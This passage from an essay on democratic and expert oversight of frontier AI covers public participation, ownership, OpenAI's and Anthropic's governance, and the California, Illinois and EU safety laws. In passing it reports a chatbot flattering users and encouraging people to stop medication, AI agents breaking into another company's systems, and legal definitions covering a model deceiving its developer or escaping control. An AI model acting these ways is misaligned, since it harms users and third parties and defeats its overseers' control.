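He objects that participation uses a lot of resources and that this leads to injustice. It could, for example, give more influence to people with free evenings and reliable childcare. Paying participants would help, and lack of money is a poor excuse for a frontier developer, since the political scientist Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, cites an estimate of $190 million for training one of Google's models in 2023. But citizens have limited time and cannot study every decision that hundreds of engineers make. Expert oversight also costs money, though it needs far fewer people.

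One objection to public participation is that it is "morally myopic" because the public has its own blind spots and creates new moral problems. A panel might worry about rude chatbots and forget the people who label violent images for a living. Experts can be just as blind, as John Stuart Mill said of the members of Parliament who never saw a strike from the workers' side. The objection is therefore a reason to get a second opinion on either group's decisions, but not to prefer experts in general.

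Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is, in theory and in practice, the wrong kind of response to the injustices that led people to demand it. Many of these people worried about discrimination. Lin mentions an algorithm, widely used in American hospitals, that gave Black patients fewer medical resources. If the patients had voted on it, the white majority might have kept it. A regulator enforcing anti-discrimination law could have corrected it without asking the majority, so this objection tends to favour expert oversight. The objection has less force when the danger is a catastrophe that threatens everyone, because then the majority has its own reasons to want protection.

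Himmelreich's view still allows democratic control of AI. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For example, an agency could be required to publish its reasons, hear complaints and answer to elected representatives. This form of outside oversight needs few ordinary citizens to run it.

### Whether AI coerces people

Maas and Moreno Inglés reject the claim that AI does not coerce. They grant that no chatbot forces people to do things the way a state forces them to pay taxes. But hospitals, banks and courts now depend on AI, so people in modern societies cannot avoid its influence.

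This uses the word "coercion" very loosely. Electricity is also hard to live without, but an electricity company does not coerce a household merely by being hard to avoid. The comparison still supports their case a little, because governments regulate electricity companies for roughly that reason.

In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that AI is becoming infrastructure, which they define by its broad effects on society, its essential role in daily life and its need for collective management. The third criterion assumes their conclusion, because the dispute is about whether AI needs collective management. Even if it does, collective management can leave technical work to specialists. Cities usually have specialists test water safety, and few people think this makes the water supply undemocratic.

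The reply about pervasive effects is stronger. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that nobody can separate a system's effects from the choices of its designers. In the hospital case, the designers used past spending on patients as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Although the unequal spending came from society, the designers share the blame because a better measure would have reduced the harm. Researchers found the fault by analysing patient records, which supports giving outside experts access to data but provides little evidence for or against public deliberation.

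Coercion is also central to the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting the people affected decide with leaving the decision to experts on ethics. Reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove which are right, so experts cannot justify imposing theirs by showing that they are correct. Giving everyone affected a say might justify the choice politically, even without such proof.

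Steingrüber and Baum think the best version of this argument is that a democratic choice would prevent illegitimate coercion. But its defenders have to show that a model's values can coerce its users, that such coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would make it legitimate, and that experts could not prevent it in some other way. The argument fails if any of these claims fails. Coercion is more plausible when someone's employer, bank and doctor all rely on the same model than when a user dislikes one chatbot's manners and can switch to another. This may be why Steingrüber and Baum want safeguards against monopoly as well as public and expert input.

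They are just as critical of the argument that large groups judge better. If Condorcet's theorem applies, it would also apply to a large group of experts, who could decide without consulting anyone else. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer to vote on, which fits badly with a case for democracy that started from doubt about whether such an answer exists.

### Participation without power

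Some supporters of participation think the main problem with existing schemes is that participants have no power. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept many of Himmelreich's criticisms, including that involving everybody would be impractical. They prefer representative groups, but insist that participation is not a sufficient proxy for power. A company can invite people to a workshop and still build what it had already planned.

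Maas and Moreno Inglés measure power with a ladder that Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, proposed in 1969. On the lowest rungs, officials manipulate citizens or educate them into agreement. In the middle, officials inform and consult people but need not act on what they hear, which Arnstein called tokenism. Near the top, citizens share decisions with officials or make the decisions themselves. Maas and Moreno Inglés add a demanding test of whether participants could refuse to have the system built at all, a choice AI developers seldom offer.

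This fits the company consultations well, since nearly all of them left the company free to ignore the result. Erman and Furendal argue that technology companies can strengthen accountability and transparency but lack the right kind of authority to democratize the global governance of AI, which is a reason to doubt that companies could fix the problem alone. A company can promise to obey a panel, but the public has not authorized the company to choose the panel's members.

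Arnstein's ladder measures how much power citizens have, not how well they use it. A panel that could veto model releases would rank high on the ladder even if it understood nothing about the test results. Mushkani and colleagues concede that fields such as medicine and criminal justice may need technical oversight or legal accountability that limits participation. They, too, say that participation is not empowering by itself. To answer Himmelreich fully, supporters would have to show that citizens can have real power and use it competently.

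Maas and Moreno Inglés propose new regulation, external audits and different forms of ownership. Regulation and audits would suit someone who cared only about protection. An auditor can reduce a company's arbitrary power over a patient without consulting her, although she might still want a way to complain about the auditor.

Zimmermann returned to the dispute in 2025 with Zeppa and two other co-authors. Their paper, *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identifies eight common "traps," sceptical arguments that look plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks, but ask critics not to dismiss it too early. Refuting eight bad arguments against participation would make participation harder to reject out of hand, but supporters would still need a good argument for it.

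Scale is a common but not very good reason for scepticism about democratizing AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that people might democratize small, specialized systems, but that democratizing large language models is an illusion because building them takes enormous effort. It compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful organizations can run. But a government can license and inspect a nuclear plant without letting local residents operate it. Likewise, even if few organizations can build a large AI system, others could still have the power to forbid its use.

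### Being heard

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) think supporters have spent too much time on how to democratize AI and too little on why. They find that supporters usually give one of two reasons. The first is that participation leads to better systems, but that would favor a committee of experts whenever it produced better results. The second is that governing AI democratically makes it legitimate, but people who say this often fail to explain why. Wielinga and Buijsman offer two arguments of their own, both based on how people ought to relate to each other.

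Their first argument starts from research on courts and other authorities. Since the 1970s psychologists have found that people are more satisfied with a decision, even an unfavourable one, when they think the procedure was fair. People care about "voice," the chance to be heard during the procedure or afterwards, and about "benevolence," the decision-maker showing that they are willing to consider people's needs. When a judge listens to someone respectfully, that person learns that the community values them, which supports their self-respect.

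Wielinga and Buijsman cite two studies of algorithms. In one, from 2019, Lee and colleagues tested an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. People did not consider it fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could try other divisions, discuss them and change the result, even though 80% of the groups kept the algorithm's division. Having a say may explain this, but people who tried the alternatives also had a chance to find out that the algorithm's division was hard to improve on, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge.

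In the other study, Martin and Waldman (2022) tested whether people judge an algorithm only by its results. When a decision was made for arbitrary or morally objectionable reasons, people considered it illegitimate whether its result was good or bad. When they had no complaint about the reasons, they considered decisions with good results more legitimate than those with bad results. People may care about reasons for their own sake, or they may expect bad reasons to cause bad results later. The study could not rule out the second explanation because participants judged single decisions.

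These findings show what people perceive as fair, and their perceptions can be wrong. If an official is charming, someone may be satisfied with a decision that was unfair to them.

Wielinga and Buijsman try to exclude this by requiring decision-makers to take people seriously. That rules out insincere consultation but permits sincere consultation in which the company keeps all the power. A kind executive could offer both voice and benevolence by listening carefully to worried citizens and telling them honestly why she disagreed, and then release the model the next day. The studies also examined people who stood to gain or lose from a particular decision about themselves. It is unclear how a company could give that kind of voice to hundreds of millions of people who might bear the risks of a release.

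Their other argument draws on the American political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that a just society lets people develop their abilities and help decide what they do and under what conditions. She thought the two main forms of injustice were oppression, which stunts people's abilities, and domination, which keeps them from sharing in those decisions. Wielinga and Buijsman infer that when an AI system shapes what a group of people do, that group should govern it democratically. Delivery drivers whose routes and pay depend on an algorithm, for example, would help govern it rather than only be consulted by its owner.

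This argument would justify real power for ordinary people, but it depends heavily on Young's definition of domination, which holds that people are dominated whenever institutions keep them from taking part in decisions about the conditions of their lives. Pettit would be satisfied if they could challenge those decisions before an independent tribunal. Someone who finds Pettit's safeguards sufficient will not accept that the drivers also need a vote. The argument is also stronger for the drivers than for people at risk from a frontier model, since a cyberattack on a hospital would harm patients whose daily actions no AI system had previously shaped.

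### Who should own AI

Public ownership would be another way to give citizens control over AI companies. Furendal observes that as long as AI stays in private hands, citizens can only react to a company's major decisions or try to restrict them. In 2023 industry released 108 foundation models, the general-purpose models that other AI products build on, while universities released 28, largely because training had become so expensive. Google's 2017 Transformer model, whose design most language models use, cost about $900 to train.

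Furendal examines arguments for collective ownership based on justice and on democracy. One argument from justice is that millions of people made the text and pictures that AI companies train on, so perhaps they deserve a share of the profits. This is easiest to defend for artists such as Greg Rutkowski, whose fantasy paintings shaped the style of early image generators without his permission. But a licence fee could compensate him without changing who owns the company.

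A licence fee works less well for the data that people leave behind as they browse and chat. One person's data are worth almost nothing until a company combines them with everyone else's. People also signed away their rights before they could know what they were giving up. Programmers had been answering each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008. When the company behind the site sold AI developers access to these answers, it told programmers who complained that its terms of service made the answers its property.

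Mushkani and colleagues argue that communities should own and manage data together because data has social origins. Even if they are right, their argument supports a claim to money or to control over the data more clearly than a claim to decide when a model is safe. An artist such as Rutkowski may deserve payment, but his paintings give him no special right to judge a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

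The democracy-based argument holds that if a technology will shape society, citizens should be able to steer its development, and that ownership might let them do so. Yet regulation already gives governments some control over private companies, and ownership does not always bring control. Furendal mentions sovereign wealth funds that buy shares as one form of collective ownership. Such a fund could buy Meta shares, collect dividends for every citizen and still be outvoted every time, because Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry enough votes to control the company. Public research programmes, state-run alternatives to private chatbots, worker cooperatives and nationalization would each give control to different people.

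Furendal finds the case for going beyond regulation most convincing if private AI companies might become powerful enough to threaten the institutions that protect justice and democracy. If a company could buy off or intimidate its regulator, stricter rules would do little good. This argument is mainly about protection, including protection of citizens' ability to govern themselves. It depends on a prediction about how powerful the companies will become, and it works only if collective ownership is safer than private ownership. Furendal warns that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership where citizens do not control the state.

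### Users who report harm

Participation can also help protect people, even if it has no value in itself. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the change about a week later. Its own checks had missed the problem, and it noticed because so many people posted about it.

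*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) develops a proposal from 2025 to collect such complaints systematically. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and act when the reports met a condition set in advance. The action could be an investigation, a warning to the public or a return to an earlier model. The administrator could be the developer, an organization that uses the system (such as a hospital) or an outsider such as a government agency.

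This is modeled on the American system for reporting bad reactions to vaccines. One case of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, because the condition has other causes. If reports of it arrive much more often than expected, officials have a reason to investigate. Dai and colleagues suggest applying the method to software that writes up doctors' appointments. Each doctor might see an occasional prescription mistake, but the combined reports could show that the software keeps getting medication schedules wrong.

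Experts need the public because they cannot imagine every way people will use a general-purpose model. A tester who knows a lot about neural networks may know nothing about the slang of teenagers in Glasgow or the routine of a dialysis ward. The people who live or work there can recognize errors that the tester would miss, even if they do not know how to fix them. This is a practical application of Dewey's reason for consulting the public.

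Social media already brings some AI problems to public attention, but it does so badly. People widely shared examples of ChatGPT's flattery because it was funny and easy to reproduce, but an error that affects only patients with a rare disease may never attract attention. Posts also don't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went well. Fifty complaints would be alarming if a product had a thousand users, but might mean very little if it had a hundred million. A system designed for reporting problems could collect the details that posts leave out, although it would also need the company's figures on how many people use the product.

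The administrator's independence also matters, because an outside administrator could publish patterns in the complaints or pass them to a regulator, which could help hold the company to account. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model when the complaints were public and embarrassing. It could have waited if users had sent them through a private form.

Even a well-run public reporting system would have large gaps. People can report a harm only after somebody has suffered it, which is too late for a catastrophe or for a model whose weights are already public. Victims also have to know that AI was involved. A patient whose hospital postponed an operation after a cyberattack has no reason to suspect a particular chatbot. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were not on sale, so no customers could have reported them. Public reporting therefore works best alongside expert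 testing before release.

The people who send in reports take part in oversight but have no say in the decision. They might learn little from filling in a form, so their participation gives the educative argument little support. Their participation is valuable because it supplies information that protects others, which would be no reason to involve them if a machine could find the same faults as reliably.

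### Private choices and risks to other people

Liberals object that most private choices need no public approval. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley imagines a town where 80% of the people are Catholic and 10% are Muslim. The Muslims want to buy land and build a mosque. If every new building needed a majority vote, they might never get one. Masley sees the same danger in how people talk about AI. If a quarter of the public likes chatbots, half dislikes them and the rest don't care, he argues, that is no reason to take them away from the people who like them.

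Masley has a similar worry about letting the public vote on how models answer questions. Answers that reflected the average American's views would be less certain about evolution than current ones, and more conservative than many supporters of democratic AI would like. He quotes Mustafa Suleyman on Google's ethics board of nine outside members. The board had no legal power to block anything, yet it collapsed within about a week, after a campaign against one conservative member. Suleyman concluded that people have to learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with. A panel drawn from the whole public would include many people whose opinions some AI researchers find offensive.

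These are good arguments against putting every product to a vote. A user should be free to ask a chatbot for a poem or an opinion about the Civil War, because other people's disapproval is not a sufficient reason to interfere. The arguments also count against extending the affected-interests principle to mere annoyance. The mosque in Masley's example may deeply upset the Catholics, but it does not put them in danger.

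The objection is much weaker when a product endangers people who never agreed to the risk. The hospital patient never bought the AI, and Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's security tests. A customer can accept a risk to himself, but he has no right to accept it for his neighbours. Masley largely agrees. He worries about "huge (including existential) risks that citizens never signed up for," and thinks the public should control whether people's neighbours have nuclear weapons.

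Regulation can address risks that people haven't individually agreed to, which matters because, as a developer might point out, nearly everything puts somebody at risk. Pedestrians don't consent to each passing car, but drivers need licences, cars have to meet safety standards, and legislatures set speed limits. The public has agreed to traffic only in the loose sense that its representatives make these rules. Similar rules for AI could require safeguards on a model's ability to break into computers without restricting its ability to write poems. Ovadya and colleagues draw roughly this line when they say that democratic governance is particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole.

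Somebody still has to check whether an alleged risk is real. Masley suspects that some opponents of data centres exaggerate the harm to local people because they dislike AI and want to stop others using it. If any claim of danger were enough to bring a product under public control, opponents of the mosque could simply claim that the mosque would cause accidents. Experts who depend on neither the company nor its opponents are usually better placed than voters to test such claims.

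After experts estimate the danger, somebody still has to decide how much of it is acceptable. The developer cannot ask the future victims for consent, because nobody knows which patients will be in hospital when an attack comes. The nearest substitute is a rule made on behalf of everyone exposed. An elected legislature can make that rule without asking citizens to review each model, though it will represent foreign patients badly. If the company makes the rule instead, its executives decide how much of other people's safety to trade for a benefit that goes partly to themselves.

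## 2023 to 2026: from company boards to legal duties and public hearings

OpenAI's founders had tried to keep its executives from making that choice for their own benefit. They set OpenAI up as a non-profit in 2015, and when it created a business to raise money in 2019, the non-profit's board kept control. The directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, as they did on 17 November 2023.

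### Boards, trustees and attorneys general

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

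James Mill thought that a check on rulers needed enough power to overcome their resistance. OpenAI's directors formally had that power, but they also needed employees to keep working and a partner to keep supplying money and computers. A public regulator would have been harder to escape, because a law on AI development would have applied at Microsoft too, whereas the board would have lost all authority over the staff if they had moved there.

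The episode is much weaker evidence that outsiders would have made a better decision, because it is unclear whether safety was at stake. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new directors hired to review the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not worries about product safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board lacked both allies and reliable information. Outsiders could easily lack reliable information too, unless they can demand documents and punish false answers.

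OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 is better evidence for outside oversight. In December 2024 the company announced a plan for its non-profit to give up control of the business. Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it is based, had legal authority to protect its charitable purpose. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

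In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring of OpenAI, with conditions. When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt a release, even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

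The committee could therefore hold back the model with ambiguous test results, which hardly anyone outside an AI company can do. But the committee is still part of OpenAI. After the restructuring, nearly all of the non-profit's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, although the committee's chairman did not. The attorneys general can enforce the conditions, but they do not read the test results themselves. Their leverage came from OpenAI's history as a charity, so they could not have demanded the same of Google or Meta. Citizens sent letters and petitions about the plan, but officials and the company negotiated the terms in private.

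Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that holds a special class of shares. These shares let the trustees choose some of the company's directors, at first one and later a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They cannot stop a release themselves, but they can appoint directors who might.

Anthropic picked the original trustees, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company presented this shareholder power as a failsafe for an experimental design. It is a sensible precaution against bad trustees, but it also gives final authority to people who profit from the company. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. These appointments are little evidence of what would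 happen if the trustees wanted to delay a valuable product and the shareholders did not.

Internal bodies like these may still be useful, since directors can learn about a problem months before a regulator does. But their powers depend on people with a financial stake in the company or on promises that someone else has to enforce, and they don't protect the public from developers that have no such body.

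### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53 applies to every frontier developer, whatever its corporate structure. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the first American law on frontier AI safety and gave its effective date as 1 January 2026. In 2024, the state's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The text that AGORA reproduces addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

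In its safety framework, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause such a catastrophe and what it will do about the danger. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses.

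The company with the ambiguous tests would have to summarise them on or before the day of release, but it would not have to wait for anyone to read the summary. A large developer has to follow its own framework, so if the framework required an explanation for every odd result, releasing the model without one would break the law. A vaguer framework might permit the release, so the act gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that weakens its framework has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change.

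Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This requirement partly covers decisions made before a release, but the public does not see the summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public, but amendments made them confidential.

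California's act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An incident can therefore reveal a dangerous weakness without meeting the definition. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 without killing or injuring anyone, so whether the act required a report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the exception describes.

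Illinois copied much of this in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours but defines them in nearly the same way. It also requires large developers to name their main owners in a statement to the state's emergency agency and to pay the agency's costs of administering the act. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework until a year later. New York has passed a similar disclosure law, the RAISE Act.

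The European Union's AI Act has required more since August 2025. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The EU presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois.

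### Who examines the companies

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to inspect a model. The Office of Emergency Services reads incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks the rules. Someone would first have to notice that a published summary left out an important test, and the people most likely to notice work for the developer.

Illinois tries to solve this by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

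The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework, not whether a model is safe enough to release. An auditor could find that the company followed its procedure and still think the procedure was bad. The developer also chooses the auditor, and the act allows it to choose a less demanding one the following year. The state is entitled only to a redacted report, so officials may know less than the private auditor whose work they rely on.

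California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, while SB 813 creates an optional, more demanding status called an Independent Verification Organization. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

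Neither law requires developers to have an audit, though an audit may reduce a developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm. Registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then promised to do this voluntarily, with evaluators of their own choosing.

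OpenAI supported both California laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that they would add Californian standards while national and international ones were still developing. The concern about cost is fair because a developer could face several audits with slightly different rules, but it is a weaker reason for having no audits at all. Illinois already lets a developer follow a federal regime instead if it includes equally strict audits.

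The European Commission can do more than any of these American bodies. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and fine developers that break the rules. If necessary, the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It does not approve each model in advance, so a developer can still release a model with ambiguous test results before the Commission examines it. A withdrawal would also come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

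| Law | What companies must disclose | Who examines it | Maximum fine | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries at release, incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours and a yearly audit report | Auditor hired by the developer, state emergency agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
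| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors' credentials and methods | Government Operations Agency, which oversees the auditors | None for declining an audit | Compulsory registration by 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Training-data summary, documents for the authorities, serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

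The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte and others introduced on 23 July 2026, could replace most of the American entries in this table. It would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits nationwide. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this kind of audit, says that the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke their licences if their work proved unreliable, which would make auditors answer to someone other than their customers. Fathom also wanted the bill to let the government make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

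Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that the bill was still awaiting a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote by the full House in December. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. People in every state would then have the same protection, but a weak federal rule could leave people in Illinois with less protection than their state law provides.

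### What legislators wanted, and what citizens may do

Legislators mostly justified these laws as protection. According to SB 53's findings, some developers' reporting is not good enough for "necessary transparency and protection of the public." The Illinois act has no statement of purpose, but its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in a release from the Illinois Senate Democrats that it was about "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs." Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk," as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The stated aims of the EU's act include "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights," as well as a working single market and more use of AI.

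Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, came closest to arguing for oversight by outsiders. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," she said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. James Mill had the same worry about people who profit from the conduct they are supposed to check. It is a reason to have an independent examiner, but not to draw that examiner from the general public.

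The other common theme is trust. According to SB 53's findings, "Greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust." In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office also presented the act as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech wanted safeguards "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe," according to the Daily Herald. People can have this kind of trust without participating in oversight, and it is only worth having if the technology is trustworthy.

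None of these reasons is educative or relational. A defender of the relational argument could still find some support in the laws, because elected representatives passed them. Citizens had more influence over SB 53 than over any of the companies' consultations, even if most never read it.

Once the laws are in force, citizens have a small role. They can read the published frameworks and summaries, and in both California and Illinois they can report a critical safety incident. The state agencies must review developers' reports but are not required to review the public's. A reporting system meant to reveal what companies have missed should do the reverse. The agencies will also publish yearly summaries that do not identify individual incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois.

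The reports are exempt from both states' freedom-of-information laws. California's legislature had to declare that SB 53 limits the public's constitutional right to see official writings, and it cited public safety as the reason. Secrecy may well be necessary for a report that describes an unrepaired security hole. Secrecy is harder to justify once the hole is repaired, because outsiders can't judge whether officials responded properly without the details.

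California's act gives employees a stronger channel for reporting dangers. A developer may not punish staff who handle critical safety risks for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a serious danger or a breach of the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month. According to the California Legislature analysis, amendments removed contractors from this protection, which is unfortunate because outside testers are often contractors. The new protection also does not cover disclosures to journalists.

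The hospital patient can't use these acts to sue the developer. Illinois expressly rules out private lawsuits under its act, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the fines. She could still try to claim damages for negligence under other laws, but she would have to prove that a particular model contributed to the attack.

Neither state lets cities and counties make their own rules on how frontier developers handle catastrophic risks. This avoids hundreds of conflicting ordinances, but it also leaves out the local bodies where John Stuart Mill expected most citizens to get their political education.

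The EU gave outsiders a larger part in writing the details. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models, with contributions from about a thousand organisations and individuals, and published it in July 2025. Many of the participants were companies, academics and campaigners rather than ordinary citizens. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show another way that it complies with the law.

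### Fines and a week's revenue

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. For example, a $1 million fine with a one-in-four chance of detection is an expected penalty of $250,000.

Suppose a large developer has revenue of $52 billion a year, or $1 billion a week. Its framework requires a week-long safety assessment, but the developer skips it to release a model sooner. The table shows the largest fines the developer could face for one violation.

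| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer needs to earn it | Expected penalty at a 25% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 10 minutes | $250,000 |
| Illinois SB 315, later violation | $3 million | 30 minutes | $750,000 |
| EU AI Act | $1.56 billion | 11 days | $390 million |

The gain from an early release is the added profit, which is less than a week's revenue because the company would have earned most of that money anyway. If the added profit were $50 million, the American fines would still be far too small to deter the developer. Even if the Attorney General were certain to find out, a $1 million fine would leave the developer $49 million ahead. The EU's maximum fine would deter it as long as the chance of detection was above about 3% ($50 million divided by $1.56 billion).

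The gap would shrink if a court treated one decision as many violations. California would have to prove 50 violations to cancel the gain, or 200 if it detected only a quarter of such cases. An ambitious prosecutor might count each missing test separately, but a developer planning its releases would probably not expect that.

SB 53 originally had a maximum fine of $10 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. That is less than two hours' revenue for the developer in the example, so cutting the maximum to $1 million made little difference to it. The cut mattered more for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the level above which the heavier duties apply. Such a company earns slightly less than $10 million in a week and more than $1 million in a day. A fixed maximum therefore deters the smallest of the large developers most, although the largest can usually do more damage.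 Setting the maximum as a share of turnover avoids this problem.

Better detection would not make a fine this small much of a threat. If Illinois's audits raised the chance of detection from 25% to 75%, the expected penalty for a repeat violation would rise from $750,000 to $2.25 million. The audits may still be worthwhile because they inform officials and the public, and customers might leave a company with a bad report.

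All these figures are maximums. The EU's fines have to be proportionate, and a developer is liable only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so its expected penalty would probably be well below $390 million. But the example considers only money, so it may also understate the deterrent. Macaulay criticised James Mill for doing the same with rulers, and executives also dislike public disgrace. A lawsuit by California's Attorney General could hurt a developer far more through embarrassment than through the fine, especially if the lawsuit exposed internal messages.

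Fines also come after the fact and cannot undo a catastrophe. An order to keep a model off the market, by contrast, takes away the profit the company hoped to make by hurrying, so the penalty grows with the incentive to hurry. Of the enforcers in these laws, only the Commission clearly has this power, and only for Europe.

### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned AI developers in public. Its speaker, Julie Menin, argued that the city had to act because the federal government was leaving the companies to regulate themselves. Donald Trump had signed a voluntary safety accord with several of them the week before. It was unusual for a city to question several developers together. The city called the hearing the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, but that is an exaggeration,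 since Altman had testified under oath before a United States Senate subcommittee in May 2023.

The companies sent other staff instead of their chief executives. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, lists the witnesses as Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and policy staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified.

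According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary' in NYC hearing* (2026), Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after the Council threatened them with subpoenas. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI received a subpoena but did not attend. It sent a letter saying it wanted to work with the city, and the city began legal action. The Council got further than a forum relying on voluntary attendance could have, but a company willing to fight in court could still avoid questions at the hearing.

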